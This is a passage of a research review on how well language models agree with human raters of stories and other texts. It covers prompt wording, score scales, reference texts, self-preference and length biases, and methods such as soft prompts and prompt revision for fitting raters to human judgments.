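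Alternatively, the raters may have treated the human story as a target and penalized stories with a different plot. Chhun and colleagues' data can be used to check this, because they include measures such as BERTScore, which estimates how similar each generated story is to the human one. If the raters were looking for resemblance, their scores should correlate more strongly with BERTScore with the human-story prompt than with the explanation prompt. If they used the human story only as an anchor, the correlation should be about the same with both prompts among stories written for the same request.

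## How well do current models agree with people about stories?

Models and people agree moderately at best about individual stories, and their agreement depends heavily on the criterion. In studies from 2026, correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 for qualities such as originality, richness of detail and plot structure, but close to zero for surprise in one study and for attractiveness in another. Disagreement among the human raters lowers all of these correlations, but it doesn't explain why some are so much lower than others. Most of the rater models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may agree with people more closely.

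### Two earlier benchmarks

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes-or-no questions about a story. It compared 12 stories from *The New Yorker* with stories that three models each wrote from the same 12 plots. Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, answered "yes" 84.7% of the time for the *New Yorker* stories and between 8.7% and 30.0% of the time for the models' stories, depending on the model. The rater models received a long explanation of each question and had to list relevant details and reason about them before answering. Even so, no rater model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. A model would have achieved a positive correlation just by rating the *New Yorker* stories above the rest.

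*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported better results. Five students rated 97 stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. GPT-4o, the best rater model, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the students when it rated each story as five different invented readers and the researchers averaged the scores. With one plain prompt, its correlation was 0.42. Some of the gain may come from the averaging rather than the invented readers.

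### Surprise and creativity in short stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 200 short stories. Half came from an online writing forum, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. On a website, 115 people rated the stories from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on 11 criteria, without knowing where each story came from. Each story received 2.2 ratings on average.

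The only rater model was Llama 3.3 70B. It rated one criterion at a time because its scores for different criteria were too similar when it rated them all at once. The prompt included a definition of the criterion, general descriptions of the five scores, and instructions to give a score followed by a short justification and a quotation from the story.

On the human-written stories, Kendall's $\tau$ between Llama's scores and people's was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. No other criterion had a higher correlation than elaboration. On the machine-written stories, Llama gave every story a 5 on six of the criteria, including creativity and originality, so the correlation is undefined for those.

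Llama also rated the human-written stories much higher than people did. Its averages were 4.77 for surprise and 4.90 for creativity, compared with 3.20 and 3.16 from people. The score descriptions may have contributed. In the prompt, a 5 meant "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality, whereas for the human raters it meant "excellent". A story with a mediocre twist can still contain clear evidence of surprise. HANNA's guidelines avoid this problem by tying each score to how early a reader could predict the ending.

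The lack of low scores can't fully explain the result for surprise, though. Llama's scores for surprise varied more from story to story than its scores for elaboration (standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.4), yet elaboration had the highest correlation.

Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the result either. If these readers agreed about surprise only as well as HANNA's crowd workers did, 2.2 ratings per story would have a reliability of about 0.22, and a perfect model's expected $\tau$ would be about 0.31. With 100 stories, the margin of error is roughly 0.15, so Llama probably achieved no more than half of the attainable agreement. Many readers may also have read the stories in translation, since 91% were native Italian speakers and the website offered an Italian version of every story. Translation could affect ratings of style, but a plot twist should still be surprising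 in Italian.

Llama's creativity scores also seem to have had a different basis from people's. People's creativity scores tended to rise with their scores for novelty, surprise and value, among other qualities. Llama's were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise.

### A model that matched a typical annotator

In a more favorable test, a model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used very short stories in which a new event replaces an old one, so the ending has to change. In one, Kimmy's flight to Paris crashes instead of landing safely. The test covered 50 such stories, each with four new endings, one written by a person and three by small models.

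Three annotators rated whether each retelling was logical, whether its events were connected ("rational"), and whether it was as complete as the original. They also marked stages of the plot, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it, and the number of stages determined a fourth score, narrativity. The table shows Spearman correlations. The last column is the ceiling $\sqrt{\rho_3}$, calculated from the reliabilities in the paper.

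| Criterion | One annotator and the other two | Gemini 3 Flash and all three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Rational | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Gemini's average was 0.44 and the annotators' was 0.40. This comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the median of three people's scores is less noisy than the median of two. The formula for $\rho_n$ suggests that this raises Gemini's average by about 10%, which would put Gemini level with a typical annotator. Gemini still achieved only about half to two-thirds of the attainable agreement.

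The results depended heavily on the rater model. Two smaller models trained specifically for rating averaged no more than 0.30 on the same texts. The task may also have been easier than rating whole stories for creativity, because the retellings were only a few sentences long and the criteria mostly concerned the plot.

### What changing the prompt did for short Persian texts

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested a wider range of prompts on 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Many are a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five annotators rated each text from 1 to 3 on six criteria. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same guidelines, which described every score. The models gave only numerical ratings.

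The researchers then tried more elaborate methods. They gave GPT-4.1 examples with human scores, took a majority vote of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, and let those three models read each other's scores and revise their own. The table shows Spearman correlations with the annotators, averaged over the human-written and machine-written texts. The ceiling is again calculated from the annotators' reliability.

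| Criterion | Ceiling | Single model (average of seven) | GPT-4.1 with examples | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Elaboration | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Creativity | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Emotion | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Attractiveness | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

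Modarres and colleagues conclude that none of these methods consistently helped. In pilot tests, examples generally lowered agreement, and the vote and the debate did about as well as the best single model on each criterion. That comparison is demanding, because a researcher can't know which model is best for a criterion without human ratings. The debate did better than the average single model on all six criteria. Part of that advantage comes from using three of the strongest models, so it isn't clear how much the debate itself contributed. Asking the models to give reasons for their scores during the debate did not improve agreement.

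The researchers also had three models compare each text with another text on the same theme and choose the better one. The verdicts depended heavily on the comparison text. Claude's correlation with people's preferences was 0.57 for elaboration and 0.34 for attractiveness, but only 0.18 for creativity. These figures describe choices between two texts, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. The comparison texts were picked at random from the collection, half of which GPT-3.5 had written, so this was not a test of good human-written references.

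Rewording the questions changed the scores considerably. Scores from the paraphrased prompt correlated with the original scores at 0.64 for originality (rated by DeepSeek-V3), but at only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration (both rated by Claude). Asking about several criteria at once had a smaller effect, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.67. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating the original prompt would reveal. The comparison also doesn't show which wording agreed better with people.

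### Large and small differences between stories

A rater model can be useful for detecting large differences between stories even if it is poor at detecting small ones. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini rate suspense in stories and humor in stand-up routines from 0 to 100 after each segment. Readers then compared pairs of machine-written continuations whose scores differed by more than 20 points, and chose the one whose suspense or humor was closer to that of a human-written continuation. The model's scores matched the majority choice of five readers in 82.5% of the suspense pairs and 72.2% of the humor pairs. Score differences of less than 10 between two points in a story were a poor guide to whether readers felt a difference.

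Showing the model its earlier scores for the same story also helped. In 20 suspense stories, the model's score and the readers' average moved in the same direction between segments 51.8% of the time when the model saw only the text, and 65.8% when it also saw all its previous scores. The gain for humor was smaller and not statistically significant. Like a reference text, earlier scores give the model a point of comparison, but they come from the same story.

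The same study had Claude Opus 5 rate complete continuations using HANNA's guidelines almost word for word. Three people rated each of 80 continuations with the same guidelines, covering eight openings per genre. Claude rated a much larger set of continuations by the same methods. Each table cell gives the score for GPT-5.5's continuations, written without special guidance, followed by the score for the human-written ones.

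| Criterion | Stand-up: people | Stand-up: Claude | Suspense: people | Suspense: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.21 / 3.71 | 4.53 / 3.41 | 4.42 / 4.58 | 4.56 / 4.16 |
| Surprise | 2.08 / 2.50 | 2.76 / 2.78 | 3.38 / 3.52 | 2.41 / 2.70 |
| Engagement | 3.46 / 2.75 | 3.66 / 2.82 | 3.54 / 3.79 | 3.09 / 2.97 |

Li and colleagues report that the human ratings generally followed Claude's. They did for the stand-up routines, where people and Claude both rated GPT-5.5's versions as more coherent and engaging. For the suspense stories, however, people rated the human-written versions slightly higher on both criteria, while Claude preferred GPT-5.5's. With only eight openings per genre, the differences in the human scores could easily be due to chance. The check also compares only averages, not individual stories, so it provides little evidence of how well Claude applies HANNA's guidelines.

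### Does human disagreement explain the weak criteria?

Careful readers can disagree about a story. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and then looks for something else he can afford. One annotator called this illogical, because a person without money can't afford anything. Another assumed that Evan had forgotten only the money for the bicycle and still had some in his pocket.

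But such disagreement can't explain the differences between criteria. In the Persian study, the annotators' average scores were equally reliable for originality and attractiveness (0.40 for both), but the average model reached 0.40 on originality and 0.07 on attractiveness.

The psychological depth ratings show the same pattern. The students agreed almost as well about engagement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70) as about empathy (0.74). GPT-4o, rating as five readers, reached 0.64 on empathy but only 0.42 on engagement, and none of the other three models exceeded 0.28 on engagement. The five human raters agreed so closely that noise in their average score can explain very little of the models' shortfall on engagement.

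### Which criteria do models and people agree on?

Models have done relatively well at rating how detailed or elaborate a text is. Elaboration had the highest correlation in the study by Tutone and colleagues, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.62 on narrative complexity in the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues. Engagement and attractiveness, which measure how much a reader enjoyed the text as a whole, were the weakest criteria in their respective studies.

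The results for emotion don't fit a simple division between objective and subjective criteria. The average model barely agreed with people about emotion in the Persian texts, but in the psychological depth study, Llama 3 70B's agreement with people on empathy was 0.68, the highest value for any model and criterion in that study. One possible reason is that a story of several hundred words can describe a character's feelings and their causes, while a single sentence may only hint at them.

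Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* that agreement between models and people depends on the kind of evidence a judgment requires. They studied ideas and products, not stories. The average ratings of six models correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained people on 1,103 ideas. In a separate experiment, information about a product's social and market context, such as its brand, significantly changed people's creativity ratings but left the models' largely unchanged. If this explanation extends to stories, models should agree with people more when the evidence is in the text than when the rating depends on something outside it, such as readers' tastes or the other stories they have read.

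These differences are larger than the effects of most prompt additions. On HANNA, Murugadoss and colleagues' full guidelines raised the average correlation by 0.056 compared with giving the model only the criterion's name. The gap between originality and attractiveness in the Persian study is 0.33, although the models had full guidelines for both.

High agreement on a criterion also doesn't show that a model has understood it. For elaboration, counting the different content words in each Persian text gave a correlation of 0.67 with the annotators' ratings, close to the ceiling of 0.75. On the human-written texts, the count matched people's ratings significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings did, although Claude was the best single model overall on originality, fluency and elaboration. A model's ratings of elaboration could therefore match people's fairly well just by reflecting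 the length and vocabulary of a text.

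## Which biases remain whatever the prompt contains?

Rater models overuse certain scores, tend to rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, and usually score longer texts higher. No experiment in this report shows that an explanation, guidelines or a human-written reference reliably removes any of these biases, and adding them to the prompt can create new ones. But a gap between model and human scores isn't always the model's error, because people have similar biases.

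### Order, labels and the score attached to a reference

Details of the prompt that have nothing to do with quality can change a rating. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their standard prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5, asked for feedback and then a score, and had no reference answer. They reversed or shuffled the descriptions, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals.

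Five models rated 2,780 answers from BIGGEN-Bench and 2,001 from FLASK, another human-rated collection. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the models' scores and human scores under the standard prompt, and how much each change shifted it, averaged over the two collections.

| Rater model | Standard prompt | Reversed | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.561 | +0.020 | +0.017 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
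| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | +0.009 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.524 | +0.003 | −0.017 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.000 | −0.024 | −0.020 | −0.036 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.500 | +0.014 | −0.010 | −0.001 | +0.003 |

The researchers recommend unconventional formats, such as descending order or letters. The gains are too small to support a general rule, and some could be due to chance. The smallest model was the most sensitive. On 320 chat answers, shuffling the descriptions lowered the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and GPT-4.1's, which served as the standard, from 0.66 to 0.51.

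Reference answers had a larger effect. For FLASK, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote extra reference answers meant to deserve scores of 1 to 4, and the rating prompt stated each reference's score. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models then tended to give the rated answer a score close to the reference's. Across the reference tests, Qwen3-8B's correlation shifted by up to nearly 0.2. References with a score of 5 generally gave the best agreement with people.

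Both the reference's quality and its stated score changed in this test, so it's unclear which affected the ratings. Showing the same reference with different scores would separate the two effects. The human stories in Chhun and colleagues' prompt had no scores, but adding human ratings to such stories could introduce this bias.

### Favorite scores and the choice of scale

On FLASK, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 when it had no reference, while GPT-4o favored a 4. Changing the order or labels of the scores had little effect on these tendencies, except in Qwen3-8B. A reference with a score of 5 made DeepSeek-V3 give a 5 less often.

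Describing the ends of the scale and asking for reasons doesn't prevent ratings from clustering either. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. The prompt described scores 1 and 7 and asked for a short justification. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 still put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion.

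A wider scale may not be a simple remedy. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The table shows the ICC between the average human score and the average model score. This version of the ICC falls if one group rates more harshly than the other.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
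|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The researchers favor a 0-to-5 scale, but the best scale varied between collections, and each collection supplied only 25 items. The differences between tasks are much larger than those between scales.

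The human raters may also partly explain the weak result on the 0-to-10 scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the shortest scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and their agreement with the women fell by 0.026.

### Do rater models prefer machine-written stories?

Chhun and colleagues had Beluga and Mistral rate newer machine-written stories for the HANNA requests. The table shows their average scores over the six criteria with the score-only prompt.

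| Writer | Beluga's rating | Mistral's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| Llama-30B | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Mistral | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Llama-7B | 3.95 | 3.83 |
| Beluga | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| GPT-2 | 2.63 | 2.64 |

Both raters scored stories by all five newer models above stories by people. This doesn't prove bias, because there are no human ratings of the new stories and readers might have preferred them too. Beluga scored its own stories lowest among the five newer models, which is the opposite of self-preference. Mistral's results are less clear, because it rated its own stories about the same as those of the two larger models.

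Crowd workers gave the human-written stories an average rating of 3.76. Beluga scored them 0.34 points lower, although it scored GPT-2's stories about as the workers did. That could be a bias against human writing. But the workers could recognize the human-written stories from the reference texts they were given, which may have raised the workers' ratings.

Chhun and colleagues suggest that larger models' stories scored well because they resemble books the models were trained on. As evidence, they report that it is easier to tell from a larger model's word probabilities whether a given book was in its training data. But this test worked no better than chance for Mistral, whose stories scored almost as well as Platypus2-70B's. They also did not measure how closely the stories resemble the books.

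### Separating self-preference from quality

A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared how different raters ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. If $r_{kj}$ is the rank that model $k$ gives model $j$'s answer, the self-preference of model $j$ among $J$ models is

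$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

All eight models ranked their own answers closer to first place than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This measure corrects some misleading impressions given by how highly a model ranks its own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but its self-preference was only 0.97 places because the other models also ranked its answers highly. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, but its self-preference was still positive.

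But the Qwen result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random errors alone would move Qwen's answers up in its own ranking. The panel placed them 6.99th, while a rater that ranked eight answers at random would place each one 4.5th on average. Random errors would move Claude Opus 5's answers down, so they can't explain the result for that model.

Adding criteria barely changed the average, which was 1.22 places when the prompt listed five criteria and 1.26 when it asked only about overall quality. The second figure comes from a random 100 of the questions. But each criterion was a single question, such as how factually accurate the answer was, with no description of each score. Physicians had not finished their own review, so the study can't show whether a model ranked its own answer less accurately than the other models did.

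Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured self-preference more objectively in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. For requirements that an answer failed, they compared how often a rater wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

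On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it reflects rare mistakes, since 97% of its verdicts were right. Failures by strong models may also be harder to spot, but when examples were grouped by similar difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. On the simpler writing instructions, only two of the 12 raters had a ratio significantly above 1, and raising GPT-5's or Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort did not clearly lower their ratios there.

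Precise criteria therefore don't guarantee that self-preference disappears. None of these experiments tested whether a human-written reference text would reduce it.

Some measurements probably overstate self-preference because they don't account for difficult questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a rater's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the difference as self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, this work attributes almost 90% of the measured effect to raters' difficulty in judging the answers.

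### Is familiarity the cause?

One proposed cause of self-preference is that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which often includes their own. Another is that they recognize their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that recognized their own text better also favored it more. The same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued that predictability was the cause. They found that model raters scored text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy to predict, higher than people did, as Ansari and colleagues summarize.

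Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing a rater's own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole cause, the self-preference ratio should fall to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs for each of nine open models, it was 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical answers. The medical result is weak evidence because most of these models already showed hardly any self-preference on those answers.

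Recognition was more closely related to the bias. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a model correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference, because a model might label outputs as its own because it rates them highly.

Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having ten models choose story ingredients from the same 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model made 30 selections of 20 descriptions each. The models then rated all 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. Each model had recognizable preferences, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

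Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other raters also scored its selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each rater's harshness, and left out the two models whose scores clustered on two values. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, which is practically zero.

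Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity, since each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so the result counts against a preference for familiar story ideas and provides little evidence about a preference for familiar phrasing.

A label alone could also change the scores. Calling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by an average of 0.43 points, whoever had made it. On research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

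When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind each answer, self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Perhaps the raters associated a product name with themselves less readily than they did the words "your own". Hiding the names did not remove the bias. Labels may matter for reference texts too. Chhun and colleagues' prompt called its reference "Human Story" and the rated text "Target Story", which could suggest that a person didn't write the rated text.

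### Length

Longer answers usually scored higher in Ansari and colleagues' study. Among answers to the same question, those twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places better, after controlling for who wrote them. The effect appeared even though the prompt for these ratings listed criteria. But one criterion was completeness, and longer answers may well have been more complete.

Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. Long medical answers still received high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

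Even so, people may reward length more than models do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modeled the difference between six rater models and people. If $z_h$ is the human judgment of a text, $z_m$ the model's judgment, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are features such as length, then

$$z_m = \beta z_h + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \cdots$$

A negative $\gamma$ for length means that the model scores long texts lower than expected from the human judgments. It was negative for all six raters on both BIGGEN-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between two chat answers. This doesn't contradict Ansari and colleagues, because a model can give longer texts higher scores but still favor length less than people do.

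The researchers estimated the negative values by predicting human ratings from the model's score and the text's features, so the values show that among answers with the same model score, people preferred longer ones. This could also happen if people and models value length equally, but the model's scores are noisy and longer answers tend to be better.

The same analysis found that people on Chatbot Arena rewarded creative and engaging answers more than the models did. The rating prompts did not include creativity as a criterion, so guidelines might reduce this gap, but the study didn't test that.

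Maia Polo and colleagues argue that some gaps between people and models may come from human biases. *Play Favorites* (2025) also cites research that found biases toward authority and style in both human and model raters. Removing a preference for length that people share can make a rater worse at predicting what people will say. But a rater that matches people's ratings can also copy their biases, which is a problem when the goal is to measure quality.

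### One impression across several criteria

A rater that likes a story may score it highly on everything, which is often called a halo effect. For example, if the lighthouse story is well written, a rater might give it a high score for surprise even if the ending is obvious.

The average scores for HANNA's human-written stories fit this pattern. Human raters' averages ranged from 3.15 for surprise to 4.43 for coherence, while Beluga's stayed between 3.11 and 3.58 and Mistral's between 3.24 and 3.69. But a halo effect can't be proved from averages, because a rater that prefers the middle of the scale would also produce a narrow range.

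Asking about one criterion at a time may help. Tutone and colleagues did this because Llama's scores were otherwise too similar. But each of Chhun and colleagues' prompts also asked about a single criterion, so if they are right that one impression of formal quality drove all their models' scores, this can't be a complete solution.

People may do the same. Chhun and colleagues suggest that human scores on the six criteria are correlated partly because readers intuitively favor well-written stories.

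The HANNA ratings could show whether the additions reduce the halo effect. For each rating prompt, researchers could calculate how strongly a model's scores for two criteria, such as coherence and surprise, correlate across stories. If guidelines help the model separate the criteria, they should lower this correlation. The target is the correlation in people's scores, not zero, but researchers would first have to correct for noise, which affects the human scores much more than the model's.

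## How can a rating prompt be fitted to human ratings and tested?

Researchers have fitted rater models to human ratings by rewriting the guidelines, showing the model annotated examples and training part of its input. All three methods raised agreement with people, but not every study measured the gain on texts that weren't used for fitting. Typical gains are small, so testing whether a single addition to the prompt helps takes many texts. For example, an increase in correlation from 0.38 to 0.45 can be statistically significant with 300 texts but not with 100.

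### What annotators do that the guidelines leave out

Written guidelines rarely cover everything that annotators consider. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* while developing a facilitator, a language model that joins a text chat between three people and decides when to speak and what to say. They needed a rater model to choose the better of two possible moves, either of which could be to stay silent.

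With the researchers' first rubric, the rater's choices agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.29). When the researchers used these choices to improve the facilitator's instructions, the rater's mistakes led to a rule that no annotator had endorsed, which was to step in after a fixed number of messages.

The researchers then had 20 people vote on 50 moments from the conversations, with four votes per moment, and studied where the rater disagreed with them. People judged a move by how the conversation was going at that point, so the revised rubric makes the rater do the same. Before considering either move, the rater must sort the conversation into one of six states, such as productive, confused or stalled, and quote its evidence. It then scores the timing of each move against what that state calls for. The rubric also caps the content score, for example at 2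 out of 5 if the facilitator misdescribes the discussion. With the revised rubric, kappa rose to 0.70.

Kappa would probably be lower on new conversations, because the researchers revised the rubric by studying these 50 moments and then measured the kappa of 0.70 on the same 50. They reported no second sample for the rater. The rater matched every clear majority, so all ten of its misses were moments where the annotators had split two to two. Either a good rubric or one fitted too closely to these cases would produce this pattern.

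### Why the test needs fresh texts

Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings of a rating prompt on 50 texts, and every wording has a true correlation of 0.40 with human scores. The measured correlations will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 wordings would score about 0.62 on average, but only about 0.40 on new texts. In practice, the wordings share much of their error because they are tested on the same texts, so the best score is inflated by less than this. The inflation still grows with the number of wordings and shrinks with the number of texts.

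Splitting the data by request is safer than splitting it by text. If stories for one request end up in both the fitting and test samples, a rating prompt that happens to suit that request will look better than it is. With HANNA, a researcher could use 32 of the 96 requests for fitting and keep the other 64, with their 640 machine-written stories, for a single final test.

### Showing the rater human annotations of the same case

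Some human judgments are hard to turn into general rules. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied whether messages written by AI assistants leak private information or omit something the task requires. They put crowd workers' labels and reasons for a particular case into the rating prompt instead of rewriting the guidelines.

Each case had two responses. The researchers labeled 60 responses themselves and compared their labels with the verdicts of four rater models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average kappa.

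| What the rater saw | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| The other response, with its annotations | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Both responses, with their annotations | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| For comparison: the crowd workers' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The second row is the fair test, because in the third the rater could read what people had said about the response it was judging. Even the second row may overstate the value of the annotations, because the prompt also contained the other response, which could have helped even without annotations. Two of the four raters also got slightly worse at spotting omissions, which the average hides.

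On new responses, the raters agreed with each other much more when they saw annotations, with kappa for leaks rising from 0.47 to 0.71. This agreement is weaker evidence, because raters that read the same annotations may agree even when the annotations are wrong.

The method requires human annotations for every case, so it saves work only if one request has many responses. On HANNA, people could rate two stories per request and the model could rate the rest. The model's ratings might then drift toward the scores it was given, as several models' ratings did when Li, Dou and colleagues added scored reference answers.

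### Training part of the input

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before it processes the text. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, placed 32 extra vectors in front of the rating prompt. These vectors, known as a soft prompt, don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them and leaves the model itself unchanged. If $P$ is the soft prompt, $x$ the rating prompt and $y$ the average human score, rounded to a whole number, training minimizes

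$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\log p(y \mid P, x)$$

summed over the training texts. In other words, it looks for the vectors that make the human scores most probable.

The researchers used replies from online-shop chatbots, which three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained the soft prompt on 9,615 replies and tested it on 1,941 others. For all four open models and all three criteria, the soft prompt gave a higher Krippendorff's alpha than a short rubric alone. With the soft prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B surpassed GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, which received only the short rubric.

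However, some starting values were extremely low, which makes the gains look larger. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 with the short rubric, partly because it used the scale backwards. Reversing its scores raised alpha to 0.39. The annotators' full guidelines raised it to 0.64, and the soft prompt to about 0.75. A researcher should therefore check how a model uses the scale before training anything. The full guidelines improved toxicity ratings for all four models but had mixed effects on the other two criteria.

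The researchers kept the training and test replies separate, with one lapse. They trained two versions of each soft prompt, from different starting values, and used the test set to choose which to report as best. This can't explain gains as large as those they found, most of which also held up over three training runs, but it matters more for the narrow wins over the GPT models.

Soft prompts also require access to the model's internals, and nobody can read them to see what standard the model has learned. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better when it was given only the soft prompt than when it was also given a written rubric. The paper reports no correlations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ranking the replies better and how much from using the scale as the annotators did.

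### Revising the prompt as ratings come in

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used the same collection but kept the prompt in words. A rater scored 500 replies one after another, and an automatic procedure revised its prompt up to six times using the human ratings of earlier replies, so each version was tested only on later replies. The researchers had tuned the procedure's settings on 49 separate replies.

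In one experiment, the mix of texts changed after reply 214, so that human scores were mostly low at first and higher later. The table shows the median percentage by which each method reduced GPT-5.4-nano's mean absolute error, compared with never revising the prompt.

| Method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the score descriptions | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
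| Adding human-rated examples | 10.5 | 5.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Revising instructions, then adding examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |

The rewritten score descriptions worked best before the change but did worse than the original prompt after it. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the revisions had become too specialized, though they did not establish the cause. Mean absolute error makes this problem more likely because, when most human scores are low, a prompt that makes the model score more harshly reduces the error even if it ranks the texts no better.

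When a run of large errors triggered the revision sooner than a fixed schedule would have, the overall error for rewritten descriptions fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points in the best of four settings. Revising this way requires a steady supply of human ratings. A sample from one group of systems may not be enough to fit a prompt for another. For example, ratings of GPT-2's stories may not be enough to fit a prompt that will rate a current model's stories.

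### A procedure for testing an addition

To test an addition to a rating prompt, a researcher should score the same texts with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Each text needs several runs per prompt, because in Yamauchi and colleagues' test, averaging five runs noticeably raised GPT-4o's agreement with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report gains from combining models, but that change should be tested separately.

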